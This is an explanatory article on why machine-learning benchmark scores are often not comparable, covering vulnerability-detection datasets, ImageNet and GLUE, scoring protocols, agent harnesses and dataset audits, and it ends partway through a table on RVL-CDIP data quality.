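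The labels are a more likely explanation. StarCoder2 flagged at least 59% of the BigVul test functions labelled "vulnerable". If only 25% of those functions really are vulnerable, more than half of the ones it flagged were harmless. The model had apparently learned to recognise code that programmers change during a security fix. BigVul labels such code "vulnerable", so the wrong labels would have raised the model's score.

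No one can say how many of the 50 points are due to the labels, because Ding and colleagues changed the labels, the split and the mix of programs together. The effects may also depend on one another. For instance, duplicates help a model more when the labels are so inconsistent that the model can only memorize them. To isolate the effect of the labels, a team would have to relabel BigVul's test functions and rescore the same trained model on them.

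### PrimeVul scores in 2026

The 2024 scores are for models that are now old, and later papers report much higher F1 on data from PrimeVul. Much of the increase comes from the choice of test examples. PrimeVul also has a paired test set, in which each vulnerable function appears next to its repaired version, so half of the functions are vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in the full test set. A system that flags everything has an F1 of 67% on the pairs and about 5% on the full test set. Papers also differ on the number of pairs. Ding and colleagues list 564, while *AEGIS* (2026) and *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) both use 435.

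Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models on six sets of function pairs. They found that F1 mostly tracked how often a model flagged both functions in a pair (rank correlation 0.86) and had almost no relation to how often it got both right (0.16). On their own set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, 67%, but it flagged both functions in 82% of the pairs and got both right in only 11%.

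The share of pairs with both answers right is a better basis for comparing old and new models:

| Model | PrimeVul pairs tested | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, retrained (2024) | 564 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 564 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (2026) | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 200 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | 200 | 18% |

The table does not show a clear gain or loss since GPT-4, because the 2026 figures have a margin of about 5 points either way and the studies used different prompts. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) likewise reports 3.7% to 9.0% for methods that learn from labelled code, although their F1 scores were about 42% to 52%.

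These results are weak evidence of how well current AI finds flaws in real software. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave each model a single function without the rest of the program, and whether a function is safe often depends on code elsewhere. The models in the table are also older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scores also depend on how the answer is obtained from the model. For six smaller models, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it ranked the vulnerable function above the repaired one in 81% to 82% of pairs. The models' written answers did so in only 50% to 57%.

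Scores are also much higher on some other test sets. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports an F1 of 83% for OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and 87% for a specialised security model, with false-positive rates of 15% to 46% for the general-purpose models. Those figures are not comparable with StarCoder2's 18% on PrimeVul because the functions, labels and class mix all differ.

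## How ImageNet and GLUE made methods comparable

Two papers that report scores on a shared test set use the same labels, split and class mix, because the organisers fix these before anyone runs a system on the test set. BigVul and PrimeVul differ in all three.

### Setting up a shared test set

The work has seven steps, and each removes at least one of the differences described so far:

| Step | What the organisers do | Difference it removes |
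|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the task | Define the classes and decide what to do with borderline cases | What the labels mean |
| 2. Collect and label the data | Gather examples from chosen sources and label them all by one procedure | Source, date, difficulty and label error rate |
| 3. Fix the split | Publish one division into training, tuning and test parts | Size and prevalence of the test set |
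| 4. Withhold the test labels | Release the test examples without their answers | Whether a team could tune its system on the answers |
| 5. Fix the metric | Choose one formula, including any averaging over classes or tasks | Accuracy in one paper and F1 in another |
| 6. Score submissions on a server | Run one program on every team's answers and limit the number of submissions | Scoring code and dropped examples |
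| 7. Publish the table | List all the scores in one place | Older scores copied from a different split |

If Papers A and B had tested their detectors on the same set of messages, and each detector had kept its recall and false-positive rate, both papers would have reported about the same accuracy and F1. Readers would have seen without any arithmetic that the detectors were equally good.

Russakovsky and colleagues describe three options for step 4. Organisers can release the test examples with their labels and let teams score themselves, but this makes it too easy to fit a system to the test. They can release neither and run each team's software themselves, which was impractical for ImageNet, with up to 100,000 pictures. Or they can release the examples without the labels and have teams send back their answers, as ImageNet's organisers did.

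With this option, the organisers also have every team's answer to every example, so they can count the examples on which two systems disagree and use the paired formulas for the margin of error. A reader who has only the two published accuracies cannot do this.

### Origins in speech recognition

Shared tests became common after DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a speech-recognition programme in 1986. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), funders had grown wary of artificial intelligence because researchers often promised more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, who managed the programme, proposed stricter evaluation to overcome their doubts. He had NIST create shared speech datasets and judged the programme by research teams' scores on them. Some researchers objected at first to two tests a year, but they later began to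 test their own systems every hour.

One of the datasets, TIMIT, first came out on CD-ROM in 1988, already split into training and test parts. It has 6,300 recordings, ten from each of 630 speakers. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, Liberman (2016) calls DARPA's method the "common task" and lists its parts as a formal metric, shared training data and an open competition.

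From 2005, the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge applied the method to photographs. By 2010 it had 20 classes, such as "bus" and "sheep". Its organisers first released labelled pictures for training and tuning, then test pictures without labels. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), this two-phase design became the template for computer vision contests, including ImageNet's.

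### The ImageNet challenge

The ImageNet collection has about 22,000 categories, and the annual challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 of them. The organisers chose categories that do not contain one another, so "dog" could not be a class alongside "Dalmatian". They replaced 321 classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added many dog breeds, and then kept the list fixed. When researchers say "ImageNet" they usually mean the 2012 data, which has three parts:

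| Part | Pictures | Pictures per class | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | public |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | public |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | withheld |

Each picture has one label, even if it shows several things. A system that answers "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple would be marked wrong if the label is "strawberry". The organisers therefore let each system give five answers per picture and counted the picture as correct if any answer matched the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures that are correct under this rule, while top-1 accuracy counts only the system's first choice. In the early years the organisers computed both, but they found that both ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5.

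Two papers that both report "ImageNet accuracy" may have used different metrics. The winning entry of 2012 had a top-5 accuracy of 83.6%, while AlexNet, the network behind it, had a top-1 accuracy of 56.5% when Recht and colleagues tested it. The systems differed slightly and were tested on different images, but most of the 27-point gap is due to the metric.

These were the best two teams each year among those that trained only on the pictures provided:

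| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | XRCE | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | UvA | 31.0% |
| 2012 | SuperVision | 16.4% | ISI | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | NUS | 13.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | VGG | 7.3% |

Winners before 2012 had used image features that researchers designed by hand, followed by a fairly simple classifier. In 2012, SuperVision, a team from the University of Toronto, trained a large neural network directly on the pictures. ISI had the same training pictures, test pictures, labels and metric, so none of these could explain the gap of almost 10 points between the two teams. The result changed the field, and a year later most of the 24 teams used networks of the same kind.

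SuperVision also submitted entries trained on extra pictures from the wider ImageNet collection, and these had an error of 15.3%. ISI did not have the extra pictures, so the fair comparison is between SuperVision's 16.4% without them and ISI's 26.2%. The extra pictures lowered SuperVision's error by about 1 point, far less than the difference between the two teams' methods.

With 100,000 test pictures, even small gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Russakovsky and colleagues used the bootstrap to compute 99.9% confidence intervals for the leading entries' error rates. In 2014 the intervals for GoogLeNet (6.4% to 6.9%) and VGG (7.1% to 7.6%) did not overlap. The intervals for the third and fourth teams, whose error rates were 8.06% and 8.11%, overlapped almost completely.

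### Why papers report validation scores

The organisers have released the test labels only for 2010. After each contest they kept a server running so that researchers could still test their systems, up to twice a week. Most papers nevertheless report accuracy on the 50,000 validation pictures. *Ristretto* (2016), a paper on reducing the computing resources image networks need, already describes this as how researchers tested their classifiers, with the private test set reserved for the official contest score.

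Researchers probably reported accuracy on ImageNet's validation set rather than its test set for practical reasons. The validation labels are public, and the organisers released scoring code, so a team could get a result at once and as often as it liked. The validation pictures are also a fair substitute for the test pictures, because the organisers collected both together and divided them at random. Once most papers reported validation accuracy, a new paper had to do the same to be comparable.

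As a result, teams ended up holding the answers and scoring themselves, an option the organisers had rejected. This could have made the scores meaningless, but the models' ranking hardly changed when Recht and colleagues tested them on new pictures.

ImageNet is still in use in 2026, though the contest is long over. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and nine other models on its validation pictures. Many developers have also used its training pictures for pre-training, in which a network learns general visual features before it learns a different task. Competition between developers has mostly moved to tests of language models.

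### GLUE's nine tasks

GLUE applied the common-task method to language in 2018. Wang and colleagues took nine existing datasets that researchers considered interesting and difficult, and brought them together on one website with one set of rules.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric | Test labels never public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation | yes |
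| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy | no |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 | no |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | 1,400 | two correlations | no |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 | yes |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy on two sections | yes |
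| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy | no |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy | no |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows when a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 | 146 | accuracy | yes |

The makers of the original datasets supplied private labels for four of the tasks. For the other five, a determined team could have found the test answers elsewhere, so GLUE relied partly on good faith. A team runs its system on all nine test sets and can upload the system's answers up to twice a day. The website lists the score for each task and an overall average.

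### One average for nine tasks

GLUE's overall score is the unweighted average of its nine task scores. If a task has two metrics, the website first averages them to get that task's score.

WNLI's 146 examples therefore count as much as QQP's 391,000. To see the effect, take two invented systems that score 85.0 on each of the other seven tasks, and for simplicity score QQP by accuracy alone:

| | QQP | WNLI | GLUE average |
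|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 90.0 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| System Q | 85.0 | 71.9 | 83.5 |

System Q ranks first because it gets 10 more WNLI examples right, although it gets 19,550 more QQP examples wrong. One WNLI example counts as much as about 2,700 QQP examples. The 10-example lead may also be luck, since a WNLI score near 65% has a margin of error of ±7.7 points.

Weighting each task by its number of test examples would not solve the problem, because QQP would then make up 92% of the score. The tasks also use different scales, so guessing scores 0 on CoLA, which is scored by correlation, but about 50 on a balanced yes-or-no task such as RTE. No single set of weights is right for every purpose, so a reader who cares about one kind of task should compare the scores for that task.

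Benchmarks that average ranks or win rates instead of scores have another weakness, which is that adding new systems can change the order of the existing ones. A win rate is the share of rival systems that a system beats, averaged over the tasks. Suppose that System A beats System B on two tasks out of three, so A leads by 67% to 33%. Two weaker systems then join. On the two tasks that A won, they finish behind both A and B, but on the third, B finishes first and A finishes last. A's win rate stays at 67% while B's rises to 78%, so B takes the lead although neither system has changed. Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular multi-task benchmarks in this way. An average of scores like GLUE's avoids this problem, because a new entry does not affect the other systems' averages.

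### From 70.0 to 88.4

When GLUE launched, the best of its makers' own systems scored 70.0. By 24 May 2019, the top score was 83.9, from a model called BigBird. To see how much room for improvement was left, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance in *Human vs. Muppet*. They paid online workers to label up to 500 test examples per task, after practicing on 20 examples. Five workers labeled each example, and their majority answers scored 87.1 on average.

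| Task | Human estimate | BigBird |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| Average of all nine | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Average without WNLI | 85.9 | 86.2 |

The human lead came entirely from WNLI. On this task no system had yet beaten the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer, and many teams simply submitted that answer throughout. Without WNLI, BigBird would have been slightly ahead. (Even that lead is doubtful. BigBird's QNLI score is from a revised version of the task, on which another model, BERT, scored 1.6 points higher than on the original. Taking 1.6 points off leaves the two averages practically equal.)

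Nangia and Bowman call their human figure conservative because the workers were not experts and had little training. BigBird's biggest lead was on QQP, where it had learned from 364,000 labelled examples and the workers had learned from 20. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write instructions that matched QQP's labels. The 87.1 therefore measures how well briefly trained workers perform, not the upper limit of human performance.

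*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by early July the top GLUE score was 88.4, 1.3 points above the human estimate. Meanwhile, researchers had found a way to generate additional training examples for WNLI, and the best score on that task had risen from 65.1% to 90.4%. A gain of that size on WNLI's 146 examples adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, more than twice the top score's margin over the human estimate.

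### SuperGLUE and its successors

Scores on GLUE had so little room left to improve that the benchmark could no longer distinguish well between new systems. Its makers replaced it with SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks. They asked other researchers for proposals, received about 30, and chose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but current systems could not. They also kept RTE and a reworked version of WNLI from GLUE. At launch, their best system scored 71.5, compared with a human estimate of 89.8.

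SuperGLUE has stricter rules. Teams may submit at most six times a month, and they must use SuperGLUE's own copies of the datasets because some other public copies have different splits. But the overall score is still an unweighted average; Wang and colleagues explain that they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks. The smallest test set, which again has 146 examples, therefore accounts for an eighth of the score.

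Researchers came to treat both benchmarks as general markers of progress in language understanding, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). But a high average score is direct evidence only of performance on the tasks in the set. Later benchmarks are broader. MMLU, for instance, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and Hardt notes that technology executives quote their models' MMLU scores to shareholders. Harder question sets such as Humanity's Last Exam have followed.

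### What the benchmarks left free

ImageNet and GLUE gave every team the same test examples, labels and metric, but the teams could still differ in other ways:

| | ImageNet challenge | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | separate track from 2014 | allowed | allowed, with a few exceptions |
| Computing power | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Model size | no limit | no limit | no limit |
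| Submissions to the server | 2 a week | 2 a day | 2 a day, 6 a month |

Training data can matter as much as the method. Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on smaller samples of GLUE's training data and scored it on the same test sets:

| Training examples per task | BERT's GLUE average |
|---|---|
| All | 80.5 |
| At most 5,000 | 75.8 |
| At most 1,000 | 70.7 |
| At most 500 | 68.5 |

With at most 1,000 training examples per task, BERT scored barely higher than the system that led GLUE at launch, which had used all the training data. On SuperGLUE, additional training on related datasets raised BERT's average score from 69.0 to 71.5.

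A shared test set lets researchers measure the effects of data and method separately, provided they change one at a time. ImageNet's organisers made this comparison for a second task, object detection, in which a system must find and name every object in a picture. The winning 2013 system had a mean average precision of 22.6%. When the same team retrained it on the larger 2014 training set, it reached 26.3%. The team's improved method, trained on the same larger set, reached 32.0%. The larger training set therefore added 3.7 points, and the improved method added another 5.7.

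Outsiders can seldom make such a comparison for today's language models because they do not know what text each model was trained on. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific examples just before the test, so that none is better prepared than the others.

Computing power and model size are harder to separate from the method. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in GLUE scores to bigger models, more computing power, more data and better designs. GLUE's website lists the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) for each entry, so readers can at least check whether the higher-scoring system is also the larger one.

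Teams can submit about 100 times a year to ImageNet's server, 730 to GLUE's and 72 to SuperGLUE's. These limits do not restrict what a team does beforehand with the public validation or development sets. For their own GLUE entries, Wang and colleagues trained each model three times and submitted the version that did best on the development set. Another team might train fifty versions and submit the best, and the published table would not show the difference.

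## Running the shared test in the same way

GLUE's website scores every team's answers with the same program, but the teams produce those answers themselves. For most other test sets, teams also do the scoring. Two teams can therefore test the same system on the same examples and report different numbers.

In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers from 2019 to 2025. The papers covered models that learn general features from satellite images and that researchers can adapt to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. They used 401 benchmarks for 1,046 evaluations, an average of 2.6 per benchmark. Of the 143 papers with the necessary data, 50 (35%) used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks used by only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

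The team also collected 11,488 published results and found 252 cases in which two or more papers described the same test, with the same model, benchmark, metric, way of adapting the model and share of the training data.

| Gap between the highest and lowest published score | Cases out of 252 |
|---|---|
| At least 5 points | 47 (19%) |
| At least 10 points | 18 (7%) |
| More than 20 points | 6 (2%) |

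Training the same model again with another seed typically changes its score by about 1 point, so chance is an unlikely cause of most of these gaps. (Few papers measure this for mapping tasks, where the variation may be larger.)

The median gap was only 0.1 points, but copied scores could account for some of that agreement. A score copied from another paper's table will match it perfectly even if nobody could repeat the test. Corley and colleagues point out that the same score appearing in several papers does not show that each team ran the experiment. If half of the 252 cases were copies, for example, the 47 large gaps would be 37% of the rest.

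Some of the 252 cases may not have involved the same test. Language models extracted the data, and five people checked a sample of 37 papers. When they checked individual results, they agreed with one another only 68% of the time. Most disagreements were about how the researchers had run the test, not the score, and this is just as hard for other readers of the papers to work out.

### One model with scores of 30.1 and 62.2

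One paper gives the satellite-image model CROMA a score of 30.1 on m-Cashew-Plantation, a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations, and another gives it 62.2. The metric is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the overlap between the predicted and correct areas by the area that either of them covers, then averages the results over the classes.

Two other models have similar gaps on the same benchmark:

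| Model tested | Lowest published score | Score in the SatDiFuser paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 (DOFA paper) | 62.2 | 32.1 |
| DOFA | 27.7 (TerraFM paper) | 53.9 | 26.2 |
| Satlas | 25.1 (TerraFM paper) | 49.1 | 24.0 |

All three models score at least 24 points higher in the SatDiFuser paper, so the cause is probably the way the test was run rather than any one model. It may be the decoder, the part that turns a model's features into a map. The SatDiFuser team used UPerNet, but the other papers describe their decoders too briefly to compare. A reader who took CROMA's 30.1 from one paper and Satlas's 49.1 from another would choose Satlas, although CROMA scores 13 points higher than Satlas in the SatDiFuser paper.

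### Preprocessing and scoring code

Preprocessing is whatever researchers do to the data before giving it to the system or the metric. For satellite images, this includes cutting them into tiles, resizing them and choosing which colour bands to keep. For scanned documents such as those in RVL-CDIP, it includes the choice of text-recognition software.

In machine translation, preprocessing can change the score even when the translations stay the same. BLEU measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human translation, called the reference. The scoring program first splits both texts into words, a step called tokenisation. Suppose the reference is "a rich-text editor" and the system outputs "a plain-text editor". Two of the system's three words match if the program keeps hyphenated words whole, and three of four match if it splits them at the hyphen.

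Post scored the output of one system in several common ways. These are the results for German to English:

| How the texts were processed | BLEU |
|---|---|
| A common tokenisation program | 31.2 |
| The same, with compound words split | 31.7 |
| WMT's official scoring program | 33.0 |
| WMT's official program, ignoring capital letters | 34.2 |

The first three scores differ by up to 1.8 points. Over 12 language pairs the average difference was about 1 point, and many papers report smaller gains than that for a new method. A mistake can have a larger effect. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both the reference and the system's output raised the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4, because the placeholders matched each other. The number of references also affects the score. Using two instead of one raised another English–Finnish score from 22.0 to 25.3.

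A reader often cannot find out which method a paper used. Post tried to identify the method in seven influential papers and could not do so for four. Researchers who study parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, have avoided this problem for decades because they all use one scoring program, evalb, with one settings file. SacreBLEU is meant to prevent the same problem in translation. Researchers give it the unprocessed translations, and it does the tokenisation itself.

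### Three F1 scores from the same predictions

Cross-validation leaves open how to combine the results from the different parts of the data, called folds. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give a real example with 1,504 texts, 15 of them positive, in four folds:

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
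| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%. Averaging precision (60%) and recall (94%) across the folds, then computing F1 from those averages, gives 73%. Adding up the counts over all folds gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and one false negative, for an F1 of 28/48, or 58%. A paper could report any of these as "F1 under four-fold cross-validation".

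Forman and Scholz compared the methods using simulated classifiers with a known true F1. Adding up the counts gave almost no bias, while the other methods could be several percent too high or too low when positives were rare. They recommend adding up the counts, but software differs. In the version of the WEKA toolkit they examined, one interface did this by default and another averaged the F1 scores.

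The methods differ even more when a classifier flags nothing in one fold, because its precision in that fold is zero divided by zero. In a second example, F1 was 77% from the total counts, 67% if the fold counted as zero and 89% if the software skipped it. With folds of equal size, accuracy is the same whether researchers average it across folds or calculate it from the total counts.

### Prompts, settings and tools

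For language models, the test protocol includes the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Several evaluation programs include GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that these programs use different prompts and temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration.

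The protocol matters more for agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent consists of a model and a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools, controls what the model sees at each step and handles errors. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, switching the harness alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

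Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected more examples, including these scores from a reduced version of that test:

| Model | In the SWE-Agent harness | In the HAL Generalist harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46% | 12% |

Claude leads GPT-5 by 22 points when both are run in SWE-Agent or both in HAL Generalist. But if one paper tested GPT-5 in SWE-Agent and another tested Claude in HAL Generalist, GPT-5 would seem better by 12 points.

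Using one harness for every model does not always settle which model is better, because a harness can suit some models more than others. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test, adding a single search tool to the harness reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the variation in scores into three parts:

variation in scores = effect of the model + effect of the harness + effect of how well the two fit together.

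If the third part is large, a ranking holds only for the harness that produced it. To measure all three parts, researchers have to test every model in every harness. Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models in the standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. This example covers only two harnesses for one model and six models chosen for being good, so it does not show how the effects of harness and model compare in general.

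### Counting attempts and judging answers

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out a formal condition for comparing two rates. It has two parts, which together are enough to make a comparison meaningful:

- Conceptual coherence: the quantities that the two rates estimate must be ones that it makes sense to compare.
- Measurement validity: each rate must be an accurate measurement of its quantity.

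A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail the first part, no matter how many patients it had.

Their examples come from safety testing, in which testers try to get an AI system to comply with harmful requests and report the share of requests for which they succeed. One study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an older one. For its own method, it generated 392 responses to each request and counted only the most promising one. For the older method, it generated a single response. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

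1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success when *p* = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 392 | 98% |

The two published rates therefore do not show which method is better. The same problem arises in tests of ability, such as when one paper counts a programming problem as solved if any of ten attempts works and another allows only one attempt.

A reader cannot convert a single-attempt score into a many-attempt score, or the reverse, from the average alone. Suppose one model always solves the same 20% of problems and never solves the others, while a second model has a 20% chance on every problem. With one attempt, both score about 20%. With 50 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the first still scores 20% and the second scores almost 100%. To convert the scores, a reader would need each model's success rate on each problem.

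Even with the same number of attempts, the judge can make two rates incomparable. When answers are free text, another language model often decides whether each one counts as a success. If α is the true success rate and *R* and *F* are the judge's recall and false-positive rate, then on average

measured rate = α*R* + (1 − α)*F*.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes:

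| | *R* | *F* | Judge's accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

The systems seem to differ by 14 points although they are equal. Using the same judge for both does not prevent this, and nor does knowing the judge's overall accuracy. If a paper reports *R* and *F* separately for each system, a reader can recover the true rate with

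α = (measured rate − *F*) / (*R* − *F*),

which gives 50% for both. Few safety-testing papers report them.

### Copied and under-tuned baselines

Most papers compare a new method with older ones, called baselines, in a single table. Baseline scores copied from other papers may have been measured under a different protocol as well as on a different split, and copying can introduce mistakes. Corley and colleagues found a paper that labels a baseline as ResNet-50, although the baseline's scores match those from an earlier experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller network.

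Running the baselines again avoids these problems but creates another if the authors tune their own method more than the baselines. Suppose two methods are equally good and each one's accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the authors try 20 settings for their own method and keep the best, it will score on average 1.9 points above its typical setting. A baseline run with one arbitrary setting gets no such gain, so the new method will seem 1.9 points better on average. Forman and Scholz consider weak or poorly tuned baselines a more frequent problem than the choice of F1 formula.

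It is useful to look up the baseline's score in its own paper. For example, the paper introducing Scale-MAE, another satellite-image model, reports 95.7% accuracy on the NWPU-RESISC45 benchmark. A later paper gives Scale-MAE 78.0% but doesn't make clear how much of the model was retrained. A new method that scored 90% would beat Scale-MAE in the later paper's table but lose to it in the original's.

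### Six recommendations and common software

Corley and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. Release the model's weights (its trained parameters) under a named licence, or explain what prevents it. In the audit, 39% of papers released none.
2. Report results on a shared core of benchmarks that suit the model's inputs and claimed uses.
3. Mark every score in a table as rerun, with its configuration, or as copied, with the source paper and its protocol.
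4. Report how much the main results vary over at least three complete repeats, or state that they come from a single run.
5. Build one evaluation program that every developer can run, with fixed task definitions and automatic checks.
6. If a paper changes more than one of the pretraining data, the architecture and the training algorithm, include a comparison that isolates the claimed improvement. Of 126 papers that name their pretraining data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used.

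The third takes authors almost no work. It does not make copied scores comparable, but it lets readers see which rows of a table they can compare directly.

Shared evaluation software would do the most to make protocols match. Satellite-image researchers have collections of datasets with fixed splits, but each team writes its own code to train and test on them, and so chooses its own learning rate, image crop and way of averaging over classes. Language-model researchers have lm-evaluation-harness, a program that runs many benchmarks and gives each task a version number. Such software makes scores comparable only if both papers used the same program, version and settings, as the GPQA-Diamond results show.

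A shared program can also put a model at a disadvantage without anyone noticing. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it checked its set-up before comparing models by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. If a team cannot reproduce a developer's score, either set-up may be at fault, but readers at least know that the score depends on the set-up.

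### Flags for scores that disagree

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that gathers published scores for language models and flags those that may not be comparable. The site holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric when they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, either between set-ups or between reporting organisations.

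Of 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 (52%) were over the limit. GPT-5, for example, has scores of 84.7% and 98.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and that gap is far too large to be chance. A group can also be over the limit simply because the organisations tested different models. This may be why Llama 3.2 has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, since the name covers several models of very different sizes.

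The 5% limit is the same whatever the size of the test set. On a test with 30 problems, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which triggers a flag even though the difference may be luck. A gap of 4 points on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions is not flagged, although it is much too large to be luck. The absence of a flag also means little for most scores, because for 98% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party reported a score, so there is nothing to compare it with.

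Readers can seldom find out why two scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues found that at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer, was not documented for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Developers documented their own tests even less well than outsiders did.

### Rules for comparing agents

Giving every agent the same harness would be unfair to a team whose contribution is a better harness. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, resolve this by asking researchers to state first what they are comparing:

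| What the researchers compare | What may differ | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Only the model | Harness, prompts, tools, environment, scoring and budget |
| Complete agents | The model, its harness and everything else inside the agent | Tasks, environment, scoring and rules on resources |

Two scores are directly comparable only if they measure the same thing under compatible conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The first score should therefore be compared with other models' scores in that harness, and the second with the scores of other complete agents. Researchers can also test whether either result holds under other conditions, such as a smaller budget, but they have to choose the conditions in advance and report the range of scores.

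When the software that runs a benchmark changes, Zhu and colleagues also recommend running several of the same systems under both versions to connect the old and new scores. Epoch AI, for example, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks and made major changes to its harness in February 2026. If three systems scored 60%, 55% and 50% before such a change and 66%, 61% and 56% after it, their order is unchanged and a reader can add about 6 points to an old score. If they instead scored 66%, 52% and 58% after it, no single correction works, and the maintainers should publish two separate rankings.

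## What a ranking on a shared test set shows

If every team runs a shared test in the same way, their systems can be ranked. Readers usually want to apply that ranking to their own documents or photographs, or to a broad ability such as understanding language. Whether they can depends on what the test set contains and what each system learned before the test. RVL-CDIP is a useful benchmark to examine because reviewers have now looked at every page in it.

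### An audit of RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP has 400,000 scanned pages, which a system sorts into 16 types such as letter, invoice and resume. The pages come from files that US tobacco companies released because of lawsuits, and all of them date from 2006 or earlier. The test set has 40,000 pages, and the highest published accuracy is 98.8%, from a model called LayoutLLM. In October 2026, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reported four problems that affect such scores:

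| Problem | Size |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10.5% of all pages |
| Duplicates | 35.2% of test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training data |
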